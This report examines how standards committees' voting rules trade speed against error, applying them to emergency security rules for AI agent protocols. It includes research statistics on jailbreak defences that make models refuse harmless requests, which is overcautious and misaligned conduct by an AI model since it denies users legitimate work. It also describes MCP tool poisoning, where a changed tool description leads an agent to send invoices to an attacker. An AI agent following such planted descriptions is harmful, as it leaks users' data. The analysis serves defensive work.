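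In one of Resnick's two examples, a hundred people approve a protocol, but five warn that it will congest the network. There is no consensus until someone answers their objection. In the other, a handful of experts settle on a well-tested algorithm, but one of them prefers his own and gets a hundred colleagues to write in to support it. The chair asks each colleague for new information, and none replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the experts' choice, even though five people favour it and a hundred oppose it.

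This rule prevents one stubborn person from blocking an urgent change, but it relies heavily on the chair's decision. People can appeal that decision, which takes more time.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for websites and browsers, has a stricter definition, under which there is no consensus if anyone sustains an objection. The chair may still record the dissent and move on. But Nottingham (2024), in *Consensus in Internet Standards*, warns that groups can get stuck trying to avoid dissent. A body whose rules require only consensus can therefore still end up waiting for everyone to agree.

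### How often one objection blocks a change

If each of a committee's *n* members independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95 to the power *n*.

| Chance that the change passes | 9 members | 27 members |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may object | 63% | 25% |
| One member may object | 93% | 61% |
| A simple majority is enough | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

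A committee of 27 that requires unanimity rejects three-quarters of proposals that each member is 95% likely to support. Letting proposals pass despite one objection more than doubles the share that pass.

The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but they often share interests or advisers. If the 27 members belonged to three blocs of nine that always voted together, unanimity would succeed 86% of the time. If all 27 always agreed, every rule would succeed 95% of the time. So in a group of like-minded members, requiring unanimity lowers the chance of success less than the table shows, although such a group is also less likely to catch mistakes.

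Strategic behaviour has the opposite effect, because under unanimity a member can threaten to object to win something unrelated, such as support for another proposal. If such threats raised each member's chance of objecting from 5% to 10%, nine members would all agree only 39% of the time, and 27 members only 6%.

### How long the last member takes

Under a unanimity rule, a change has to wait for the slowest member, even if everyone eventually agrees. Suppose each member takes ten days on average to approve a change, and their approval times are independent and exponentially distributed. A member who has not yet decided then has the same chance of doing so each day, however long they have already taken.

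With nine members still to decide, the first approval arrives after 10/9 days on average. The next takes another 10/8 days, then 10/7, and so on. When only one member is left, the committee must wait ten more days on average. Adding up the steps gives these times:

| Approvals needed | 9 members | 27 members |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5 or 14) | 7.5 days | 7.1 days |
| Two-thirds (6 or 18) | 10.0 days | 10.6 days |
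| All but one (8 or 26) | 18.3 days | 28.9 days |
| Everyone | 28.3 days | 38.9 days |

A larger committee takes longer to reach unanimity but not a majority, because it also has more members who might decide quickly. Not requiring the last member's approval saves ten days in both committees.

One unusually slow member makes the difference between unanimity and majority voting much larger. If eight members each take ten days on average and the ninth takes 60, perhaps because a legal department has to review every change, unanimity takes 66 days on average, while a majority of five still takes under nine.

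The voting rule matters less when everyone is waiting for the same thing. If no member will decide until a laboratory has tested a fix, and they all approve it on the day the results arrive, a majority vote takes as long as a unanimous one. The maintainers should then try to speed up the test.

These times cover the approval of a finished text and exclude drafting. The model also assumes that a vote closes as soon as enough members have approved. A fixed voting period, such as MCP's seven days, removes the time saved by closing early.

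### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

Letting one person decide everything would be fastest. *The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains why a group might accept a slower rule. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs for a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up.

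External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions others make against that person's interests. They fall as more people must agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because anyone can block a decision that would hurt them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people must agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

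Decision-making costs rise so steeply because each member's consent becomes irreplaceable. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a property owner needs neighbours' consent to depart from the zoning rules. If every neighbour must agree, the most stubborn can demand nearly all the value of the project. Some towns instead let a project go ahead unless 20% of the neighbours protest. A stubborn neighbour then has good reason to accept a modest payment, because the owner may not need their consent.

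The waiting times above can show how an attack changes the best rule. Suppose that a nine-member committee is considering a security requirement, and that each member whose approval is unnecessary expects to lose $45,000 on average by being overruled. Delay costs $5,000 a day in ordinary times and $20,000 a day during an attack. The total costs are then:

| Approvals needed | Average wait | Total cost in ordinary times | Total cost during an attack |
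|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 7.5 days | $217,000 | $329,000 |
| 6 of 9 | 10.0 days | $185,000 | $334,000 |
| 7 of 9 | 13.3 days | $156,000 | $356,000 |
| 8 of 9 | 18.3 days | $136,000 | $411,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 28.3 days | $141,000 | $566,000 |

The committee does best with eight approvals in ordinary times and five during an attack. Unanimity costs only slightly more than the best threshold in ordinary times, but it is by far the worst choice during an attack. The dollar figures are invented, but any increase in the daily cost of delay lowers the best threshold or leaves it unchanged.

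Buchanan and Tullock recommend different voting rules for different kinds of decision, because people will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property but will accept less for routine public services. By the same reasoning, a standards body could require many votes to ban a feature that some members' products depend on, and fewer to tell users to switch it off for a month.

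Their theory assumes that the people who bear the costs of a decision also take part in making it. But when a security standards committee delays a fix for an AI agent, much of the cost falls on users, who usually have no vote. The committee's members may therefore choose a slower voting rule than users would want.

### What slowed down internet standards

Real committees also slow down when more money is at stake. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studied 2,601 drafts submitted to the IETF's working groups between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was changing from an academic network to a commercial one. Drafts that became proposed standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision.

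Simcoe wanted to know how much of the delay came from companies fighting over whose technology would win. A draft might also be slow because it is complicated, so he compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards, such as experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working groups, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. The non-standards documents took 595 days on average.

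Simcoe then measured the share of people on each group's mailing list who wrote from commercial addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. When he compared only documents from the same working group, the effect was 5.4 days per point, so its exact size is uncertain.

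The delay was greatest for standards near the top of the internet's layers, where companies were inventing new applications. Protocols for AI agents are in a similar position today because competing companies are building products on them while the technology changes quickly. Standards with authors from universities and non-profit organisations also took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to offer companies in return for support.

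Simcoe did not compare voting rules, because the IETF used rough consensus throughout. His mathematical model treats consensus as unanimity, although the IETF's rule gives no single person a veto. His results therefore suggest that delay persists without a formal veto if people can still prolong the argument.

Some of the delay may also have been useful. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while the committee argues, and the committee waits too long only if the winners gain a private advantage and the losers are hard to compensate. A committee could therefore save time by making compensation easier, for instance by giving a company a few extra months to replace a banned feature.

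### Counting silence as agreement

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets standards for telephone and data networks, sped up its approval process without giving up its preference for agreement. Under its older procedure, a group of experts finished a draft and then met again nine months later to approve it. ITU says delegates flew in from around the world to sit in silence, which showed that nobody opposed the text.

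In 2001 the ITU introduced an alternative procedure for standards without policy or regulatory implications. The procedure, as set out in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), has up to three rounds:

1. The ITU publishes the draft for four weeks. If nobody comments, other than to point out typographical errors, the standard is approved.
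2. If there are comments, experts try to resolve them and usually publish the revised draft for another three weeks. If nobody comments this time, it is approved.
3. If comments remain, the draft goes to a meeting, which must get at least three weeks' notice. The meeting tries to reach unopposed agreement. If it fails, the standard still passes unless two or more of the member countries present oppose it.

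One commenter can therefore delay a standard, but one country cannot block it at the final meeting. In the blocking model above, letting a standard pass despite one country's objection would raise the success rate with 27 countries from 25% to 61%. A country can also ask for four more weeks to consider its position. If a meeting revises the text, any country present can say that the revised text has policy or regulatory implications, which may send it back to the slower traditional procedure. The latest edition of the rules, which ITU (2024) lists as in force, kept the same basic process.

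According to ITU, approval and publication took about four years until the mid-1990s, two years until 1997, and an average of two months under the new procedure. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* gives shorter times for the older procedures, including nine months for 1996 to 2000. Two months is a large improvement even on Lightwave's figures, though some of it came from replacing paper with electronic documents. Neither source's figures include the time experts spend writing the draft.

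Governments made a similar change to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments formally accepted it. Few governments opposed the amendments, but many never completed the paperwork. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect.

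The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules. Two-thirds of the governments voting must first adopt an amendment. It then takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of governments, or from governments whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects is not bound by the amendment.

| | Old rule | New rule |
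|---|---|---|
| ITU technical standards | Delegates show at a meeting that nobody opposes the text | Silence for four weeks is enough |
| SOLAS technical amendments | Two-thirds of governments must formally accept | Takes effect unless enough governments object |

Tacit acceptance made the treaty's amendments predictable, but not quick. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. In April 1988 governments adopted new rules, including warning lights to show whether such doors were open, and these took effect in October 1989. Normally, at least 24 months must pass between circulating a proposal and its taking effect. In 1994 governments agreed that they could cut this to 18 months in exceptional circumstances.

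The new rule was also slow to introduce. The 1974 treaty needed formal acceptance by individual governments and did not come into force until May 1980. A standards body that wants a faster voting rule should adopt it before an emergency, because it will have to use the old rule to make the change.

A short objection period has its own risk, because silence may only mean that a member has not read the proposal. If members take ten days on average to respond, as in the waiting model, half of them will miss a seven-day deadline, a quarter will miss a 14-day deadline, and 5% will miss a 30-day one. Requiring active approval from everyone would still be much slower, since all nine members would respond within 14 days only 8% of the time. A standards body could reduce the risk by phoning every member on the first day to confirm that they have seen the proposal.

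### The best case for unanimity

Voluntary standards work only if companies follow them, which is a strong reason to seek everyone's agreement. Suppose five members of a nine-member committee vote to require agents to reject changed tool descriptions, but the four who lose make 70% of the agents in use. If those four ignore the rule, it protects at most 30% of users. Waiting three more weeks for everyone to agree might protect far more people, provided the companies then comply.

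A unanimity rule gives the smallest company on the committee the same power to block a change as the largest. The tonnage test in SOLAS fits the problem better, because it lets governments block an amendment if their ships together make up half of the world's fleet. A body for agent standards could let members block an emergency change if together they serve at least half of the affected users. The body would need reliable figures on users, which companies may be reluctant to share.

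Unanimity also protects minorities. In an emergency, a majority of large companies could pass a requirement that only they can afford to meet, and they would have an incentive to call it urgent. Smaller companies could not stop them without a veto or a supermajority rule. This protection matters most for permanent rules, because a majority can do only limited harm with a measure that lasts a month.

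Finally, the person who objects may know something the others do not. For example, an engineer may have noticed that a proposed fix breaks hospital systems. A majority that can outvote the engineer may not bother to investigate.

However, a body can get most of this benefit without giving anyone a veto. Under rough consensus, the group has to answer a serious technical objection even if only one person raises it, and Resnick adds that this holds even if the objector gives up and leaves. He also warns against two kinds of false agreement that pressure for unanimity can produce. Members may give in because they are tired of arguing, or two members may drop valid objections to each other's proposals so that both pass. In either case, the flaws remain in the text.

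Nottingham describes a related problem in which the most patient people win because everyone else stops taking part. This favours large companies that pay staff to attend every meeting, so a long search for unanimity can hurt the minorities it is meant to protect.

Nottingham notes that US and EU policies favour standards developed by consensus, so a body that dropped consensus altogether would lose this advantage. But those policies also state that consensus does not require unanimity, which means a body can give up individual vetoes and still benefit.

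### How unanimity can let bad changes through

A unanimity rule does not guarantee that few bad changes pass. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled a jury whose members each have some private evidence and vote without talking to each other. They showed that if jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can lead them to convict more innocent people than a majority rule would.

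The same reasoning applies to a committee that must agree unanimously to adopt an amendment. Suppose one member's tests suggest the amendment is harmful. Her vote against it matters only if all eight colleagues vote in favour, since otherwise the amendment fails anyway. If all eight are in favour, their evidence probably points the other way, so she may conclude that her tests were wrong and vote yes. But her colleagues may be reasoning the same way and voting yes despite their own doubts.

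Suppose that good and harmful amendments are equally common, that adopting a harmful one is as bad as rejecting a good one, and that each member's private evidence is right 80% of the time. For nine members, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model gives these error rates:

| Rule and behaviour | Harmful amendments adopted | Good amendments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 2% | 2% |
| Unanimity, and members follow their own evidence | Under 0.001% | 87% |
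| Unanimity, and members vote strategically | 13% | 37% |

When members vote strategically, a member whose evidence points to harm still votes for the amendment about three-quarters of the time. As the committee grows, the share of harmful amendments it adopts approaches 16% under unanimity but falls towards zero under majority rule.

The result depends on members not sharing their evidence. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) argues that jurors have good reason to reveal what they know if they want the same outcome and can take a practice vote first. The formal rule then matters much less because they can combine their evidence. Standards committees talk a lot before they vote, so the error rates above are probably too high for most of them. But members whose products compete do not all want the same outcome, and some may hide evidence that would embarrass their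 employer.

Some experimental evidence supports the theory. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported in 2000 that many people in laboratory juries voted to convict under a unanimity rule even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. The juries' verdicts fitted the theory less well than the individual votes did.

The danger is probably greatest in an emergency, when members have little time to talk and each may assume that someone else has tested the fix. Tacit acceptance could make this worse, because a member with doubts can stay silent. A quick safeguard is to have every member write down what they tested and what worries them before seeing anyone else's answer.

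### A low threshold now and a high one later

A standards body can use different voting rules for different decisions. For example, it could let a simple majority adopt a temporary measure and require a supermajority to make it permanent. The low threshold allows a quick response, and the expiry date limits how much the measure can harm members who voted against it. Members will also know more about the attack by the second vote.

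A Publicly Available Specification from ISO or IEC needs only a simple majority to pass, but it lapses after six years unless the committee converts it. Converting it to a full international standard takes a two-thirds majority. Another simple majority can convert it to a Technical Report instead, but Technical Reports cannot contain requirements. Six years is far too long for an emergency rule on AI agents, though the same combination of a simple majority and an expiry date would work with a term of a few months. The NFPA's temporary amendments also expire, but its double vote makes them harder to pass.

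What happens when the term ends matters as much as the two thresholds. Suppose that five of nine members can adopt a temporary rule, and that the body wants seven to agree before the rule becomes permanent. It could write the expiry provision in several ways:

| When the term ends, the rule | 7 for, 2 against | 5 for, 4 against | 4 for, 5 against | 2 for, 7 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless seven confirm it | Stays | Ends | Ends | Ends |
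| Lapses unless five confirm it | Stays | Stays | Ends | Ends |
| Stays unless seven repeal it | Stays | Stays | Stays | Ends |

Any three opponents can end the rule if it lapses unless seven members confirm it. If it instead stays in force until seven vote to repeal it, any three supporters can keep it indefinitely, even after two of the five members who first voted for it have changed their minds.

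The default also affects bargaining before the vote. If a rule will lapse unless members renew it, its supporters have to offer concessions, such as more time for small companies to comply, whereas its opponents have to offer something if the rule continues by default and they want it changed. If some members are absent or abstain, the side that benefits from the default wins more often, because the other side has to find the votes.

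For AI agents, a temporary rule should usually lapse unless a supermajority confirms it. Otherwise a bare majority could use an emergency to pass permanent rules that it could not pass in the normal way. The main risk is that three companies with vulnerable products could block confirmation and end the protection while attacks continue. As with an interim final rule, a single renewal based on fresh evidence would reduce that risk, and a simple majority should be enough to grant it. The body should also forbid the majority from readopting the same rule under a new name, since a 90-day measure that five members can renew indefinitely is in effect permanent.

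## Choosing between acting now and deliberating first

A standards body should keep deliberating only while each extra day prevents more harm from mistakes than it allows from attacks. That usually means issuing an easily reversed warning at once and taking weeks or months over a permanent rule. Acting quickly can also cause harm, as it did in July 2024 when a security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers.

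### How long to wait

A short formula captures the trade-off. Suppose that attacks cost users *h* for each day without a rule, and that a wrong rule costs *C* before the body corrects it. A rule adopted immediately has a chance *p*₀ of being wrong. After *t* days of deliberation that chance falls to *p*₀ exp(−*t*/*k*), where *k* is larger if the committee finds mistakes slowly. With *k* at 20 days, the chance halves every two weeks. The expected cost of waiting *t* days is

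*ht* + *Cp*₀ exp(−*t*/*k*).

Another day of deliberation adds *h* to the cost and saves (*Cp*₀/*k*) exp(−*t*/*k*) by making a mistake less likely. The saving shrinks over time, and the committee should stop when it has fallen to *h*, which happens after

*t* = *k* ln(*p*₀*C*/(*hk*)) days.

If the result is negative, waiting never pays and the committee should act at once.

For example, suppose an immediate rule has a 40% chance of being wrong, *k* is 20 days, a wrong rule would cost $100 million and each day of delay costs $0.5 million. The best delay is 20 × ln(40/10), or about 28 days, by which time the chance of a mistake is down to 10%. If attacks cost $2 million a day, the committee should act at once. If the rule is easy to reverse, so that a mistake costs only $50 million, the best delay is 14 days. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the answer can change:

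| Days of deliberation | Expected cost in the first example | If attacks cost $2 million a day | If a mistake costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 14 | $27 million | $48 million | $17 million |
| 28 | $24 million | $66 million | $19 million |
| 90 | $45 million | $180 million | $45 million |

In the first example, adopting a rule immediately is better than waiting 90 days, even though the immediate rule has a 40% chance of being wrong. A committee that learns slowly also has less reason to wait. If *k* were 80 days in that example, the best delay would be zero.

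A standards body can estimate *h* by multiplying the number of incidents a day by the typical loss, counting only the harm that the rule would prevent. It can estimate *C* by multiplying the daily cost of complying with a bad rule by the number of days it would take to withdraw it. The body controls that number of days, which is why an expiry date helps. It could estimate *p*₀ from the share of its past urgent amendments that it had to correct, and *k* from how soon reviewers found the faults. Most bodies have had too few emergencies for these estimates to be reliable, so they should try a high and a low value of both *p*₀ and *k* and see whether the answer changes.

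The formula assumes that *h* stays constant and that a rule works on the day the committee adopts it. But harm may jump when someone publishes the attack, and makers need time to comply, so the committee should redo the calculation when the facts change.

The committee should also calculate how long to deliberate on each measure separately. With *p*₀ and *k* as before, it should immediately issue a stopgap that prevents $1.5 million of harm a day and would cost $10 million if it were wrong. Once the stopgap has reduced the daily harm from $2 million to $0.5 million, the committee can spend 28 days on a temporary rule. If that rule leaves only $0.2 million of preventable harm a day, and a mistake in the permanent text would cost $400 million, the committee can spend 74 days on that text.

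### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the business security software company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small update to help detect new attack techniques, and the update crashed them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). TechTarget reported that airlines stopped services and that hospitals and government agencies were disrupted. Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

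CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one part of the software that was built to take 21 inputs, while another part supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value. The program that checked updates had been written as if all 21 would be supplied, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one.

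CrowdStrike had a slow and a fast channel for sending changes. Through the slow one, it released new versions of its software to its own staff first, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The fast channel, which it used to respond to new threats, had no stages and gave customers no such choice. CrowdStrike has since added both, and it now tries each fast update on a small group and watches for problems before sending it to a larger one.

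The CrowdStrike outage is only partial evidence against haste. The update was routine, and the mismatch that caused the crashes had been in the software since February, so another month of discussion might not have found it. A short trial would have found it, and might have delayed the update by an hour. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have been affected.

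Microsoft now requires such trials from the security companies in its partner programme. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) says they must release updates gradually and monitor the effects. CrowdStrike says it meets the new requirements. A standard for agents could set the same condition for emergency fixes, which would delay the fixes by a few hours even during an attack.

### Defences that refuse legitimate work

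A hasty security rule is more likely to make AI models refuse harmless requests, a failure that is easy to miss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences against jailbreaks on six older open-weight models. The strongest, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering. With Self-Defend, the models accepted at most 8.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 7.5% to 31.5% without any defence. On Google's Gemma model, it blocked every unsafe prompt but could make the model refuse more than half of the safe ones. The safe prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, so the refusal rate for everyday questions would be lower.

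Some defences made models less safe. PriorityGoal, for example, cut the share of unsafe prompts that a DeepSeek model accepted from 18% to 7.5%, but raised a Llama model's share from 7.5% to 26%. A committee that tested this defence only on DeepSeek and then required it for every model would have more than tripled the share of unsafe prompts that the Llama model accepted.

Adding a new filter after every attack makes a model fail to answer more harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often this happened on a set of 100 harmless prompts. The rate was 8% with no effective defence and between 8% and 39% with a single one. When the researchers combined the defences, it rose to 83%, close to the 81% they would expect if each defence made its mistakes independently.

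A quick test can easily miss that a new defence makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), models with either of two defences refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, the defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points. A committee that tested them only on ordinary tasks would have concluded that they caused almost no unnecessary refusals.

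For agents, refusing more does not always improve security. *Ajar* (2026) measured both the unnecessary tool calls that defences allowed and the legitimate ones they blocked. With one model, the strictest of four defences blocked nearly five times as many legitimate calls as another, but was only the second best at stopping unnecessary calls.

Filters can do much better on a narrow subject. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers for weapons-related requests refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If an agent service handles a million legitimate actions a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them stops 500, and one that blocks 8% stops 80,000. An emergency rule that requires a filter should therefore set a maximum rate of false refusals, and makers should measure that rate on both ordinary and sensitive-looking requests.

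### The case for speed

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow rules the pacing problem. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the idea to Gary Marchant, who argued in 2011 that technology was changing faster than regulators could respond. Later writers described the resulting choice as between "reckless action" on too few facts and "paralysis".

Standards for agents have the same problem. MCP is released every six months, so attackers could learn of a flaw months before the next release. Waiting for complete information may also be futile, because attackers will have new methods by the time the committee understands the old ones.

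However, a fast-changing technology does not necessarily need new rules quickly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers tend to panic about new inventions and that general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts usually cover the harm. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, disagree because AI systems are opaque and act autonomously. Both are partly right about tool poisoning. A company could probably sue a provider that stole its invoices under existing law, but that law does not specify which check the makers of agent software should add this week.

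Marchant favours "soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary standards, because it can change faster than legislation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he concedes that companies follow guidelines more readily when they gain from doing so, for example because their products then work together. Companies get that benefit from following MCP's message format, but not from following its security rules. A voluntary notice can update a standard quickly, but it may need to be backed by a contract or certificate to change what companies do.

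### The case for deliberation

An essay from the think tank AEI compares a regulator to a company that can postpone an investment. The option to wait is valuable because the company may learn something useful before it commits its money. The essay also acknowledges that while the regulator waits, companies using the technology have to plan without knowing the rules. In the formula, that uncertainty belongs in *h*, along with the harm from attacks.

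Deliberation can also make it harder for large companies to write rules that suit themselves. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, left the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. An emergency rule requiring every maker of agent software to staff a security team around the clock could have a similar effect on small developers.

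A slow process does not prevent harm to small companies. Dickinson describes legislatures as both slow and easy for organised industries to influence. He also warns of "ossification", in which agencies face so many procedural requirements that they stop making rules and instead issue informal guidance, which gets less public scrutiny. Limiting what an emergency rule can require and how long it can last would protect small companies better.

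Quick rules are also more likely to be brittle, because their writers know only the first version of the attack. For instance, the 737 MAX directive relied on pilots to manage a fault that needed new software. Specific rules can also age badly. Dickinson cites a 1980s US computer fraud law, which courts interpreted in conflicting ways for decades until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021.

A committee can reduce this risk by regulating what an agent can do rather than how an attack is worded. The Model Context Protocol blog describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. A rule that removes one of the three from an agent before it handles sensitive files would still work if attackers reworded their instructions, although it would also make some useful agents impossible.

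A bad emergency rule can damage the trust a standards body needs in the next emergency. CrowdStrike's customers had let it change their computers without asking. After the outage, the company promised in *Channel File 291 Incident* to work on "regaining your trust and confidence". It also gave customers control over when updates arrive, which will slow down some urgent ones. Silence can damage trust too, especially if users learn that the maintainers knew about an attack and did not warn them. A body can limit the damage by stating how sure it is and publishing an account of its mistakes. CrowdStrike published its first account five days after the outage.

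### Temporary rules as experiments

A temporary rule lets a body act on what it knows and decide again when it knows more. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues for such laws, especially in response to newly recognised risks. An expiry date can also shorten the best delay. If a wrong rule would take 200 days to withdraw but expires after 100, *C* halves, and the best delay in the first example drops from 28 days to 14.

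Other scholars are less optimistic. Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams note that people may have to bear the burden of adjusting twice, once when a temporary law begins and again when it ends, and that the law itself may be worse. Quandt, summarising a 2025 study of US states that he co-wrote, concludes that expiry dates help most when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires a deliberate decision. That fits the experience of US agencies, which left many interim rules in force without ever reviewing them.

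A committee that sets an expiry date for a rule will learn little from the trial unless it also decides in advance what to measure. Counting real attacks would usually take too long. Suppose 1% of companies suffer an attack each month and a rule halves the risk. In one month, the committee would expect two or three attacks among 500 companies with the rule and five among 500 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers can learn more in a day by sending each product a few hundred harmless imitations of the attack. They can also count how many legitimate actions the product refuses.

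Developers can test some changes before they are added to the standard. MCP's maintainers suggest first trying a new label for tools as a private field in one's own software, then proposing it with evidence of how people used it. Other companies' clients will ignore the field, so the experiment can show whether the label is useful but not whether the industry would adopt it.

### A timetable for a new exploit class

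The timetable below is a proposal that combines procedures different bodies already use separately. Nobody has tested the combination. The timetable assumes a committee of nine, and its dates are deadlines, so the committee should move faster if attackers are already causing serious harm.

| Stage | Who acts | Trigger | Vote | Expiry | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Two security officers, named in advance | A working attack on several products, and a stopgap that users can reverse | Both officers agree to issue a notice | Day 10 | The stopgap interrupts essential services |
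| By day 7 | The committee | Tests show that the stopgap works | The notice continues unless five members object | Day 45 | Reworded attacks get past the stopgap |
| By day 30 | The committee, after at least two makers have tried the draft | The stopgap is too weak, or too inconvenient to keep | Five members adopt a temporary rule | Day 120 | Imitation attacks still succeed, or false refusals exceed the limit |
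| By day 90 | The committee, with an outside reviewer | The date itself | Five members can renew the rule once, after publishing the evidence | The next revision, or nine months if sooner | Nobody has collected any data |
| Next revision | The full membership | The temporary rule goes on the agenda automatically | Seven of nine make it permanent; otherwise it lapses | None, but a vote on corrections within a year | Makers claim to comply but have changed nothing |

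The harder a measure is to reverse, the more people must agree to it. Two people can issue a notice because it lasts only ten days and asks for something simple, such as disconnecting a tool. At day 7 the notice continues by default, so members cannot end it by replying slowly. Someone should still phone all nine members to make sure they have read it.

If the attack is still secret, the officers should send the first notice privately to the makers of affected products. The 30-day deadline matches the shorter disclosure windows that Anthropic and Project Zero are introducing, so a rule would be ready when a finder publishes. The expiry dates overlap by at least two weeks after day 7, so that a late vote doesn't leave users unprotected.

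Each warning sign should lead to a set response. If a stopgap interrupts essential services, the officers can exempt those services the same day. If imitation attacks still succeed at day 30 or later, the committee should withdraw or replace the rule, since a useless rule gives companies false confidence. Many attacks will never get past the first stage, and a jailbreak that works on only one hosted model does not meet even the first trigger.

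### Tool poisoning on this timetable

Invariant Labs published a description of tool poisoning on 1 April 2025, so a public warning would not have revealed a secret. The two officers would have told companies that day to disconnect any tool server they did not trust. Nobody had reported a victim, but the notice would have done little harm if the danger had turned out to be small.

In the following week, the committee would have tested possible stopgaps. An obvious candidate is to let tool servers connect only to approved addresses, which Microsoft's *MCP03* recommends among other measures. This can stop a poisoned tool that the company runs itself. It would not have stopped the attack in Microsoft's finance agent example, where an outside provider ran the server and the agent sent the invoices to an address the company had already approved. The committee would have done better to have companies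 review every change to a tool's description. Microsoft advises treating such a change like a change to the agent's own instructions.

By 1 May, the committee could have adopted a temporary rule requiring clients to show each tool's full description and block any changed description until the user approved it. Two client makers would have tried the rule first. The main risk is that honest providers update their descriptions so often that users approve every change without reading it. If a company used 20 tools and each description changed once a month, staff would see about one request per working day, which seems manageable. If each description changed daily, staff would probably stop reading the requests.

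At the review on 30 June, the committee would have looked at how many imitation attacks still worked and how quickly users clicked "approve". If the rule was helping, five members could have renewed it. The next version of MCP came out on 25 November 2025, 238 days after the disclosure. Seven votes could have made the rule permanent in that version.

In practice, the standard changed more slowly. MCP's June 2025 version came with "improved security best practices", according to Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). But the main changes listed on the Model Context Protocol blog for the July 2026 version still did not include a check on changed descriptions. By then, Microsoft was reporting attacks on companies.

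In the finance example, a client that followed the temporary rule would have blocked the changed description until someone approved it. However, client makers could have ignored the rule unless a certificate depended on it.
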